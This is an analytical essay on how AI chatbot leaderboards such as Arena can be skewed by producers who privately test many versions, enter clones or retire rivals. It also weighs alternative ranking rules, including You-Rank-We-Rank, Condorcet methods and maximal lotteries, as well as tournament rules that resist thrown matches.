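Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later gave a less favourable account. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes his interview with the *Financial Times*, where he said the results "were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun's remarks are consistent with what happened on Arena, but he was talking about Llama 4's benchmark results in general, so they don't settle whether Meta broke Arena's rules.

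This episode and the 27 private tests are separate problems. Maverick probably fell 30 places mostly because the two versions were different products. A rule that the released model must match the tested one would have prevented that, but it would not stop a producer from testing 27 versions and releasing the one that scored highest.

### How much luck is worth

Suppose a producer tests N versions with the same true score. Each measured score has a random error, roughly normal, with standard error σ. The highest of the N scores will then be too high by an average of

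e(N) × σ,

where e(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 versions and 2.0 for 27. It grows slowly, because each new version helps only if it beats the best so far.

On Arena's scale, a model with n votes against opponents of similar strength has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points, or about 11 points with 1,000 votes and 6 with 3,000. The last two columns of the table show the expected excess in points.

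| Versions tested | Excess in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

These are modest gains, but the top two models on Arena's text list were only 7 points apart on 22 November 2026.

LMArena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains. In their main text, they report a simulated gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, but in their summary of findings they mention about 100 points for 10. Luck alone would produce the 50-point gain only if each version had fewer than 200 votes, but LMArena normally collects at least 1,000.

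The two sides disagree mostly about what counts as a gain, because real versions differ in quality as well as luck. Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version has 1,000 votes, which adds random error of about 11 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23 points. On average, the highest measured score will be about 35 points above the mean, with 27 of those points due to quality and 8 to luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical note behind LMArena's reply, objects that the simulation mixed quality with luck, and argues that helping producers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

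This is a reasonable defence of the 27 points, with two reservations. First, a producer that enters only one version doesn't get the same help, and Singh and colleagues show in another simulation that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one this way. Second, "best" means best liked by Arena's visitors. In its first response to the study, LMArena wrote that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing", The Decoder reported. After Maverick, one might want more evidence that the models those visitors like also meet other users' needs.

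Singh and colleagues also tried the practice on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they matched. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena correctly replied that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. With intervals that wide, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But the objection was that a producer can publish whichever copy the noise favoured, and that remains true. LMArena also saw no evidence that the copies' rankings would differ, which made some sense while models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. Now that Arena gives every model its own rank,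 two identical copies would appear in different places.

LMArena's better argument is that the luck wears off. If a model enters the public list with n₀ votes from private testing and then collects n₁ new ones, the remaining excess is roughly

original excess × n₀ / (n₀ + n₁).

A model chosen as the best of 27 versions, with 1,000 votes each, starts with a score about 22 points too high. The excess falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and about 2 after 9,000, so it is a concern mainly in launch week.

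Dropping the votes from private testing would remove the excess immediately. Hays and colleagues note that a producer can't benefit from lucky test results if the public ranking uses only fresh votes. Arena can do this, as it showed when it rescored Claude Fable 5.

Instead, it labels the scores. LMArena first promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the producer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under a broader rule introduced on 18 September 2025, Arena marks any model tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. Arena does not specify how many are enough, and the early votes still seem to count.

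### What the organiser decides

Singh and colleagues also criticise the organiser's choices, starting with how often each model appears. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while no Reka model exceeded 3.3%. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

Appearing often doesn't necessarily raise a model's score, because Arena's weighting, which was improved in July 2025, is meant to correct for it. But a company that serves its own model also sees every prompt visitors send to that model, and no weighting corrects for that. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Testing more versions also brings in more data. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts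 with one version on the site and 19.4% with three.

To measure the effect of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. They then tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. An AI judge compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% over the copy without any. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, both copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the copy without it.

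LMArena objected that the 112% came from a fixed test with no human votes, so it did not measure a gain on the arena itself. The objection is right about that figure, but Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received from the arena in December 2024 came back word for word in January. A company with a large sample of one month's prompts therefore has some advantage in preparing for the next month's.

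The organiser also decides when to retire a model. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement affected 89% of fully open-source models, 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. The lack of notice is harder to defend than this modest difference in rates.

Retiring one model can change the order of those that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the first kind common early on and the second kind common later. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When D was retired halfway through, B kept its early wins and did not meet D on the later tasks, where it would usually have lost. B ended up ranked too high, and the final order of the four changed completely. Weighting by how often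 each pair meets cannot correct this, because the missing battles would have involved a different kind of task. Arena's prompts have shifted in this way, with the share in Russian rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

Several rules changed after the dispute. LMArena promised to record retired models in a public list from 15 June 2025. By April 2026, Arena had also adopted a rule that would have covered Maverick. A producer can launch a model on Arena shortly before its general release, but it has to confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The producer can't stop the testing of a public model once it begins, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

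Arena's current policy still lets producers test several versions of an unreleased model, "subject to our system's constraints", and see the results privately. It doesn't commit Arena to publishing how many versions were tested for each entry. That number would be easy to disclose, and readers could use it to estimate how much of a new model's score might be luck.

Arena can also change what it measures. On 12 October 2026, it replaced one of the scores on its leaderboard for AI agents. The old score measured how quickly a model recovered from command-line errors, so a model that made no errors got no credit. The new score counts errors per command. Many models moved on the leaderboard, and Arena published its reasons for the change. The new score looks like an improvement, but an organiser that can compare several formulas before choosing one has much the same freedom as a producer with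 several versions of a model. Outsiders rarely learn which formulas the organiser rejected.

### Why it can pay to enter copies

A producer could do the same without private testing by releasing several near-identical models and letting them all compete in public. Economists call the general problem strategic candidacy, where candidates may enter or leave an election to change who wins. Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton introduced it in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (2001). They considered voting rules that elect any candidate whom all voters rank first. They proved that, under any such rule, unless one voter dictates the outcome, some candidate can change the winner by entering or withdrawing. The candidate can do this even without winning, as C does in the three-model example.

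That theory treats each candidate as a separate person who decides only whether to run. But an AI producer can enter as many candidates as it likes, and Hays and colleagues studied when it would want to enter clones. Their assumptions favour Arena. Every vote follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, every pair gets the same number of votes s, and the only error comes from chance.

Adding a clone has two effects. The clone gets its own votes, and the luck in those votes gives the producer another chance of coming first. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect, and it can only help the producer. The clone is also a new competitor for every other model, which slightly shifts all the fitted scores. This shift can help or hurt the producer, but it changes any one model's chance of winning by at most an amount proportional to 1/√s.

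The theorem says when the extra chance outweighs the disturbance. There must be classes of models that matter to the producer, such as open-weight models, in which two things are true:

- The model has at least some fixed probability δ of coming first.
- There is also at least a probability δ that none of the producer's models comes first.

If so, once there are enough models and enough votes per pair, adding another copy raises the producer's expected payoff. The conditions make sense because cloning a model with no chance of winning produces another with no chance, and a producer that is certain to win has nothing to gain. Between these extremes, the benefit of the extra chance stays above some minimum, while the disturbance shrinks as votes accumulate.

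Entering several copies of a model can greatly increase a producer's chance of first place. If ten producers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance. If one producer enters five copies while the others still enter one each, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. With 91 copies, its chance would be 91%.

But the theorem doesn't establish how many models or votes are enough, and with more votes, fewer pairs of models are close enough for luck to matter. To test realistic sizes, Hays and colleagues took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true ones. They added between one and five clones of each model in turn, simulated each leaderboard's average number of votes per pair, and recorded the rank of the highest-placed copy. Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. Further clones also helped, but each added somewhat less. The gains were larger for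 models with many close rivals and on leaderboards such as coding and expert prompts, where each pair had no more than about 30 votes.

These simulations may understate the problem. Published scores contain some luck, so they are probably more spread out than the true scores, and models with closer scores change places more easily. On the other hand, an organiser might notice five identical entries and refuse them.

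It would be harder to refuse versions that differ slightly and have a legitimate purpose. On 27 July 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text leaderboard twice, at its "high" and "max" settings. Users have good reason to want both results, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to exploit chance. Even so, it got two chances at a lucky score, while a producer with one setting gets one. Hays and colleagues propose a ranking rule, You-Rank-We-Rank, meant to remove this advantage without requiring the organiser to decide which entries are clones.

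### Adding entries to reorder other models

Even without luck, an extra entry can also change the order of other models. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination. In the three-model example, B leads A by 118 wins to 112. Suppose someone enters four clones of B, and each clone has 100 battles against every other model. A beats each clone 52–48, as it beats B, while B splits its battles with each clone 50–50. A gains 208 wins and B gains 200, which puts A ahead by 320 to 318.

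| Entries added | A's total wins | B's total wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 118 |
| Four clones of B | 320 | 318 |
| Four clones of A | 312 | 310 |
| Four clones of C | 352 | 398 |

If every pair of models gets the same number of votes, a new entry helps A relative to B whenever A beats that entry more often than B does. A's producer can submit clones of its own model, which help A as much as copies of B would. B's producer would prefer to submit clones of C, which B beats more often than A does.

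The second row also shows that cloning can backfire. If B's producer had entered the four clones to get more chances of first place, the clones would have put A first instead. This doesn't contradict Hays and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that a single scale explains all the votes. Under that assumption, the better of two models has the higher win rate against every possible entry, so adding entries can't reverse their true order. Here the votes don't fit a single scale, because A beats B but B does better against C. A producer can therefore change the order of A and B by adding entries, however many votes the site collects.

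Fleisig and colleagues measured the effect on real votes, using the same 100,000 votes and 55 models as in their tests of dishonest voting. For each target, they looked for the existing model whose clones would help it most, and added up to ten clones with the same battle results as the original. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places. As with dishonest votes, models with many rivals just above them moved most easily. Finding the best model to clone took little computing, since there were only 55 candidates.

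Ten clones are a lot on a list of 55. An average model in that dataset has about 3,600 battles, so ten clones of it would add about 36,000 to the original 100,000. On Arena's current text list, the same proportion would mean nearly 80 new entries. As with the slanted prompts, copying results also copies any luck in them, which may account for some of the 15 places. Fleisig and colleagues also combined the clones with slanted prompts and gained 45 places, but both methods copy luck, so that figure has the same weakness from two sources.

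An outsider would have trouble carrying out the attack on Arena today, because the current policy lists only first-party models, which should keep people from entering copies of someone else's. Producers can still choose which of their own models to enter. A company could enter a small model that its flagship beats more often than the flagship's closest rival does, and offering a small model would not look odd.

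Ordinary product lines may already have this effect. When Fleisig and colleagues tested removing model families, they found that one of Google's Gemma models and Claude 3 Sonnet each ranked two places higher with the rest of their family included. Randomly deleting votes could explain some of the shifts they found, but not the boosts from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families.

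## Ranking rules that remove the gain from extra entries

Hays and colleagues propose You-Rank-We-Rank, a rule under which producers rank their own models. The rule uses those rankings to cancel the benefit of a second chance at a lucky score.

### Producers rank their own models

The rule has three steps:

1. Before the votes come in, each producer lists its entries from best to worst.
2. The organiser collects votes and fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual.
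3. The organiser cuts each entry's score to the lowest score among that entry and all the entries its producer placed above it. The cut scores give the final ranking.

The first entry on each producer's list keeps its fitted score. No later entry can have a higher final score than an entry its producer placed above it.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena, where the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. To see why an extra copy stops helping the producer, suppose that a single entry would have been equally likely to get either score, for an average of 1,060.5. The table shows the producer's best score with two copies.

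| Copy the producer listed first | Current rule | Averaging rule | You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that scored 1,069 | 1,069 | 1,069 | 1,069 |
| The one that scored 1,052 | 1,069 | 1,060.5 | 1,052 |
| Average | 1,069 | 1,064.75 | 1,060.5 |

Because the copies are identical, the producer can only guess which one will score higher. It gets the higher score half the time and the lower score half the time, so on average it does no better than with a single entry.

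The averaging rule in the table follows a peer-review method that Weijie Su proposed in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2022). Researchers have tried the method at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Authors who submit several papers rank them, and where the reviewers' scores contradict an author's ranking, the method replaces the conflicting scores with roughly their average. This reduces noise well when the set of papers is fixed. But if someone enters an extra copy, lists it second and it gets a lucky score, averaging still raises the score of the copy listed first. Half the gain from the extra entry therefore remains, and taking the minimum instead of the average removes it.

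Hays and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result for any number of copies and any order in which producers list them. With enough models and enough votes per pair, a producer can gain at most slightly by departing from entering each distinct model once. A small gain remains possible because, as under the current rule, each new entry slightly shifts all the fitted scores. The theorem requires many models because part of the bound in the proof shrinks only as models are added.

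In simulations based on Arena's published scores, the average gain from copies was close to zero, even with five copies and few votes per pair of models. A few models in crowded parts of the list still rose by up to about two places, compared with around eight under the current rule.

The rule depends on knowing which entries share a producer. A company that entered a copy through a partner would appear on two separate lists and regain its second chance.

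### When producers get the order wrong

If producers rank their models correctly, the cuts never increase the largest error in the scores. Suppose every fitted score is within 10 points of the true one. A model's cut score is no higher than its own fitted score, so it is at most 10 points too high. It also equals the fitted score of that model or of another at least as good, so it is at most 10 points too low.

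In the simulations, correct self-rankings also improved the overall order, often putting tens more pairs of models in the right order. When Hays and colleagues added errors to the self-rankings, You-Rank-We-Rank usually stayed more accurate than the current rule. On a list of about 300 models, it lost its advantage only when the producers put roughly 300 pairs in the wrong order.

A producer may also have a reason to misreport. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model. Neither can lead the overall list, but the open-weight model might lead the open-weight category. If the producer ranks the two honestly, bad luck for the closed model will also lower the open-weight one. It can avoid this by listing the open-weight model first. Hays and colleagues prove that the gain from such misreporting vanishes as votes accumulate, but this result is of limited use, because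 with that many votes a producer would gain little from entering copies anyway.

The confidence-based variant, one of two proposed, applies a cut only between models whose confidence intervals overlap. Once the intervals of two models no longer overlap, the producer's opinion of them doesn't affect the ranking, so with unlimited votes the ranking is correct whatever the producers submitted. However, the bound on what a producer can gain from copies rises by the probability that some interval misses the true score.

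The per-leaderboard variant computes the cuts separately for each category, so a closed model can't affect scores on the open-weight list. Honest ranking is then a producer's best choice with any number of votes, provided it enters each model once. But two models may appear in opposite orders on the overall list and within a category, which could confuse readers.

Producers that don't know which of their models is best could find out through private testing, since comparing a handful of models takes far fewer votes than ranking a whole field.

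A more serious gap is that the analysis assumes all the models arrive together. On a live site, a producer could enter a copy, see its score, and then enter another at the top of its list, where nothing caps it. By repeating this until a copy did well, the producer would regain the extra chances at a high score. Making producers add new models at the bottom would stop this, but an older model's score would then cap a better new one. Combining that requirement with the confidence-based variant might work, since a clearly better model would escape the cap, but Hays and colleagues leave the problem open.

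### Copies that change the order of other models

You-Rank-We-Rank addresses gains from luck, and its guarantees assume that a single scale of quality explains all the votes. When that assumption fails, the rule can't stop copies from reordering models. In the three-model example, adding four clones of A moves A ahead of B. The clones have the same number of wins as A, so cutting scores to the minimum changes nothing and A stays first.

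In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a standard for voting rules that addresses this problem, called independence of clones. Options are clones if every voter ranks them with no other option in between. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether the winner comes from that group, or which option outside it wins. This is a much weaker requirement than the independence condition in Arrow's theorem, and some rules that are not dictatorships satisfy it, though the Borda count does not.

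*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines clone invariance for ratings in a similar way. If a new entry has exactly the same results as an existing one, it must get the same rating, and no existing rating may change.

Real copies do not have exactly the same results, because each collects its own votes. Suppose A, a copy of A, and B are equally good. Only luck separates them, so any rule that treats all entries alike will put each first a third of the time. A's producer wins two-thirds of the time, up from half without the copy. No clone-invariant rule can prevent this unless it also uses information about who submitted what, as You-Rank-We-Rank does. An arena may therefore need both clone invariance and a rule that uses this information.

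An organiser can limit the effect of copies by keeping the Bradley-Terry fit but giving similar entries less weight. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia et al., 2025) proposes this for learning from human preferences, where near-duplicate answers can distort the result. The method still gives each entry a score. If five identical versions of B each had a weight of one fifth, the fit would return the original scores. Copies of B would no longer help A, but B would still rank above a model that beats it. The organiser would also need a reliable measure of similarity, and producers would have a reason to disguise their copies.

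Fleisig and colleagues suggest limiting how many similar models a producer can submit at once, and also tested a change to the formula. They first order the models by head-to-head results. A win by the model in place r then counts as

(1 − β) + β/r

wins, where β sets the strength of the correction. They found the best compromise between limiting large boosts and preserving the original ranking at β = 0.75. In the three-model example, B's 48 wins over A would count as 30, which puts A first. The scores would then no longer predict how often one model beats another.

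The idea comes from a variant of the Borda count that gives one point to a voter's first choice, half a point to the second and a third of a point to the third. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count, and Nauru has used this variant. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found strategic nomination in both countries, but it had much less effect in Nauru.

On Arena's released votes, with ten clones added, the correction cut the largest boost from 15 places to 8, but the average boost rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The method seems to prevent the largest jumps without reducing ordinary gains, which are what most producers near the top would want.

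### Rules based on head-to-head results

A Condorcet rule, which ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, gives stronger protection. In the three-model example, A comes first, and it would still beat every other model if someone switched all 100 votes between B and C or entered any number of clones of B.

If the majorities form a cycle, no entry beats all the others. Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn developed, then give each entry a probability of winning. The probabilities are set so that an entry drawn from the lottery does at least as well, on average, as any rival in a head-to-head comparison. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 100%.

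Cycles occur among AI systems. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes one among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network, which judges positions, beat a version with a policy network, which suggests moves, in 70% of games. The policy version always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

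The next table compares average win rates with the maximal lottery for these results, before and after someone adds two copies of the value version.

| Program | Average win rate | With two copies added | Lottery | With two copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value version | 55% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 62.5%, split among three |
| Policy version | 65% | 47.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Zen | 30% | 45% | 25% | 25% |

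The copies move the value version from second to first by average win rate, but leave the lottery unchanged. Among the original three programs, the policy version has the best average because it always beats Zen. But it gets the smallest share of the lottery, because its weakness against the value version, which has the largest share, matters more.

Balduzzi and colleagues' own method, Nash averaging, scores programs using a game in which two players each choose a program, or a random mixture of programs, and try to beat the other's choice. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly. Each program's score is its average log-odds of winning against the equilibrium mixture, where the log-odds for a win rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

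Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle of three programs, in which each beats the next 99% of the time. Each gets one third of the mixture and a score of zero. If someone adds a copy of the third program, it and its copy get one sixth each, and all the scores stay at zero. A plain average of the log-odds would rank the second program highest, because it now nearly always beats two opponents.

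In the three-model example, the equilibrium mixture consists only of A, because A beats both B and C. On Arena's scale, A scores 0, B scores −14 and C scores −70. Each score is the model's result against A, so votes between B and C don't affect the scores.

Scores can also jump when a tiny change in the data changes the equilibrium. In another of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three programs start in a cycle, and one of them gradually becomes stronger. All three scores stay at zero until that program starts to beat both of the others. One rival then drops from joint first to a score equivalent to about an 18% chance of beating the leader.

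### Counting the votes a ranking contradicts

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that produces an ordinary ranked list. The method starts from an older voting rule, Kemeny-Young, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes. In the three-model example, the order A, B, C contradicts 48 + 40 + 30 = 118 votes and B, A, C contradicts 122, so A comes first.

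Finding the best order this way is NP-hard. Sixteen entries already have about 21 trillion possible orders. Soft Condorcet Optimization therefore gives each entry a rating within a fixed range, such as 0 to 100, and looks for the ratings that minimise

Σ N(a, b) / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b)/τ)),

where N(a, b) is the number of votes for a over b, θ_a and θ_b are the ratings, and τ controls how smooth the count is. A vote for a over b adds almost nothing if a's rating is far above b's, and almost 1 if it is far below. Under the Bradley-Terry fit, by contrast, the penalty for an unexpected vote has no upper limit, which helps explain why upsets move those scores so much.

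Lanctot and colleagues prove that the best solution gives a Condorcet winner the highest possible rating. In their example of how Elo differs, two voters rank A, B, C and three rank C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others three to two, but Elo puts A first because A has seven wins in total to C's six.

The proof assumes that the computer finds the best solution, which its usual search method doesn't guarantee. On real voting data with up to 500 options, the search put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the number of options. With more than 500, it did so only 56% of the time. Arena's text list has 427 models, not far below 500.

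Copies can't displace a Condorcet winner under this rule, but they can change the winner when the results form a cycle. Suppose the three Go programs play 100 games per pair. The order that contradicts the fewest results puts the value version first, the policy version second and Zen last. With two extra copies of Zen, the best order puts the policy version first and the value version last. So the original Kemeny-Young method, which Soft Condorcet Optimization approximates, is not independent of clones.

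The method suits tests in which each task produces a complete ranking. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) treats each game as one voter and uses the method to combine results from 19 games and, separately, from 360 generated games.

### What head-to-head rules need from the data

The drawback of ignoring B–C votes is that the A–B votes become decisive. If three people who voted for A over B switch sides, B wins that pairing 51–49 and takes first place. Under the current rule, four switched votes would replace B with A in first place, so the two rules are about equally fragile in an example this small.

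The difference grows with the number of models. Arena's 9.2 million text votes average about 100 for each of the 90,951 possible pairs of its 427 models. A result from 100 votes has a standard error of about 35 points on Arena's scale, compared with 3.5 points for a score based on 10,000 votes against many opponents. If the better of two models wins 51% of battles in the long run, as the scores of the top two imply, it would win a majority of 100 votes only about 54% of the time. Many pairs also have far fewer votes than average, and a pair has none if Arena retired one model before adding the other.

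An attacker could change the leader with a few votes on the right pair of models, but if the site drew pairs evenly, that pair would appear only once in about 91,000 battles.

Lanctot and colleagues tested several rules on incomplete data by simulating contests among 20 players of known skill. Maximal lotteries and the Borda count were among the least accurate, especially when players mostly met opponents of similar strength. Soft Condorcet Optimization came closest to the true order when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. Elo did about as well when opponents were drawn at random, but worse when they were matched by skill. Soft Condorcet Optimization is probably the most practical Condorcet rule for an arena.

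Readability is another obstacle. In the three-model example, a maximal lottery gives A 100% and both B and C zero, so it doesn't show whether B is better than C. On a list of 427 models with a Condorcet winner, the other 426 would all show zero. This is enough to choose a winner, but most producers and buyers also care about the other places.

### Rating models and prompts together

Copies of prompts can distort a ranking much as copies of models do. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by treating evaluation as a three-player game. Two players, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model and try to give the better answer. The third player chooses prompts and earns points when the two answers differ in quality. The method finds an equilibrium of this game, counting identical choices as one. A model's rating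 is how much the king would gain or lose by always choosing it while the other two players kept to the equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 17 models and 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added up to 500 copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, it had already fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings. Because the judge may have favoured its own answers, its first place is weak evidence of its quality, but the repeated prompts didn't change its equilibrium rank.

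The guarantee covers only exact copies, but someone who floods an arena with Hungarian questions would write many different ones. For near-copies, Liu and colleagues report only that the rankings changed gradually when they added them. They tested copies of prompts, not copies of models.

Marris and colleagues' deviation ratings avoid choosing among many Nash equilibria. They use a looser kind of equilibrium, in which a mediator may coordinate the players' choices and no player gains by committing to one fixed choice instead. The method looks for the equilibrium in which players would lose the most by switching. A model's rating is the expected gain from switching to it, which is always zero or negative. The ratings are unique, and adding exact copies of models or tasks does not change them.

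On LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, this produced a four-way tie for first among Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each was especially good at a different task. The tie may describe the results fairly, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants one model choose among the four.

Both methods also need results for every model on each prompt, while Arena compares only two. Liu and colleagues had the judge compare every pair of models eight times on every prompt, which took more than half a million verdicts for only 17 models. They say the method can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware, but would be difficult to scale further.

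Ignoring repetition also discards information about what users need, such as when thousands of people ask for help with the same kind of code. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes a similar objection to Nash averaging. Because copying a task has no effect, the organiser can't give an important task more weight, and the final scores may rest on only a few tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes this control away from the user.

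### When users want different models

All these rules are designed to find one order that suits everyone. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether the top of the list includes a model that suits each large group of users. They call a ranking locally stable if, for every k, at most 1/k of users prefer some model outside the top k to every model in it.

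They illustrate the problem with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. In a second population, everyone's favourite is a, b or c. The two populations produce the same percentages in every pairing, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models from a to f in both cases. A top three of a, b and c suits the second population well. In the first population, however, 40% of users prefer f to all three, which exceeds the one-third that local stability allows.

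Counting votes by pair can't distinguish these populations, so the method needs several votes from each user. It chooses a small group of models that suits many users, sets those users aside, and repeats the process for the rest. To build a ranking, it does this for top groups of increasing size and lists the models in the order they appear.

The proven guarantee is weak for a leaderboard. It allows the share of dissatisfied users to be about 16 times the ideal 1/k for a single group of k models, and about 64 times for a full ranking. A bound of 64/k is below 100% only when k exceeds 64, so it gives no guarantee for the top ten.

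The method did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models from Arena's data and simulated groups of users whose preferences clustered around the rankings for different kinds of prompt. When users within a group mostly agreed, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and top five. It failed only for the top five when users disagreed more, and passed in every case when they disagreed a great deal. Both versions of the new method passed every time.

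Using it on Arena would require collecting votes differently. Each user would have to make a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k, and the site would have to choose each pair based on earlier answers. The average Arena voter has cast far fewer votes than that.

Local stability would limit one use of copies. In the first population, a producer could fill the top three with copies of a, while a locally stable ranking would have to include f there. But dishonest voters could use the same protection. Anyone who controlled slightly more than a tenth of the accounts could use them to rank one model first, and a locally stable ranking would have to put that model in the top ten.

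## Tournament rules and thrown matches

Contestants in a tournament can change the ranking by losing on purpose. Two of them may collude by agreeing that one will lose to the other, or one may tank, which means losing without a partner because the format rewards a worse result. Theorists have worked out how far a rule can reduce the gain from collusion. Tanking depends more on how the stages of a competition fit together, and most of the evidence on it comes from sport.

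### Measuring the gain from a fixed match

The standard model is a round robin in which each pair plays once and every match has a winner. A tournament rule takes all the results and gives each contestant a probability of winning the title. The rule is Condorcet-consistent if a contestant that beats everyone else is certain to win the title, and monotone if losing a match never raises a contestant's own chance.

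An organiser can easily satisfy both conditions by giving the title to an unbeaten contestant if there is one and otherwise drawing a winner at random. But if ten contestants play, nobody is unbeaten, and X has lost only to Y, then X and Y each have a 10% chance of winning. If Y instead throws the match against X, X becomes unbeaten and is certain to win, so the pair's joint chance rises from 20% to 100%.

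Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, proposed a measure of this weakness. A rule is k-strongly non-manipulable at probability α, or k-SNM-α, if for every group S of at most k contestants

Σ r_i(T′) − Σ r_i(T) ≤ α,

where the sums run over the members of S. Here r_i(T) is contestant i's chance of winning under the honest results T, and T′ is any set of results that differs from T only in matches between members of S. The group can't change its matches against outsiders. The measure assumes that members care only about whether one of them wins, as a sponsor with two teams in the same event might.

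### Why some pair can always gain a third

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Their chances of winning the title add up to 1, so the joint chances of the three possible pairs add up to 2, and at least one pair has a joint chance of no more than two thirds. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, any pair can raise its joint chance to 1 by throwing the match between its members. If A deliberately loses to B, for example, B is unbeaten and must get the title. At least one pair can therefore gain at least one third, however the rule picks a winner from the cycle.

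Adding contestants that lose to all three extends the proof to larger tournaments. Cycles like this occur in practice, as with the three Go programs that Balduzzi and colleagues described.

An organiser can get below one third only by giving up Condorcet consistency. The random-pair lottery from voting theory, for example, would pick one match at random and give its winner the title. Two contestants could not raise their combined chance of the title by fixing their match, because one of them would win the title either way if that match were picked. But an unbeaten contestant in a large field would rarely win the title.

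Many common rules let a pair of contestants raise their joint probability of winning by far more than one third by throwing a match. Suppose the title goes to the contestant with the most wins, and 101 contestants stand in a circle where each beats the next 50, so everyone has 50 wins. However the organiser breaks the tie, some neighbouring pair has a joint chance of at most 2/101. If the would-be winner of their match throws it, the other has 51 wins and takes the title outright, so the pair gains at least 98 percentage points.

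Choosing the contestant with the most wins is therefore close to the worst possible rule on this measure. When every pair plays equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks contestants in the same order as their win counts, so applying Arena's ranking code to a round robin has the same problem.

### Rules that reach the bound

Schneider and colleagues proved that a knockout with a randomly drawn bracket limits any pair's gain from throwing a match to one third. Suppose j would beat i in an honest match but agrees to lose. The agreement can help only in brackets where i and j meet and j, playing honestly, would not win the title. Call these brackets bad. In a bad bracket, at least one opponent that j could face on the way to the title would beat j. Let k be the last such opponent.

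The proof turns each bad bracket into two harmless ones:

- Swap i's part of the bracket with k's. Now j loses to k before it can meet i, so there is no match to fix.
- Swap j's part with k's instead. If j still meets i, it can beat every opponent that remains after that match, so it would win the title honestly.

The second swap needs a few more exchanges to ensure that no two bad brackets lead to the same harmless one. There are therefore at least twice as many harmless brackets as bad ones, so at most a third of all brackets are bad.

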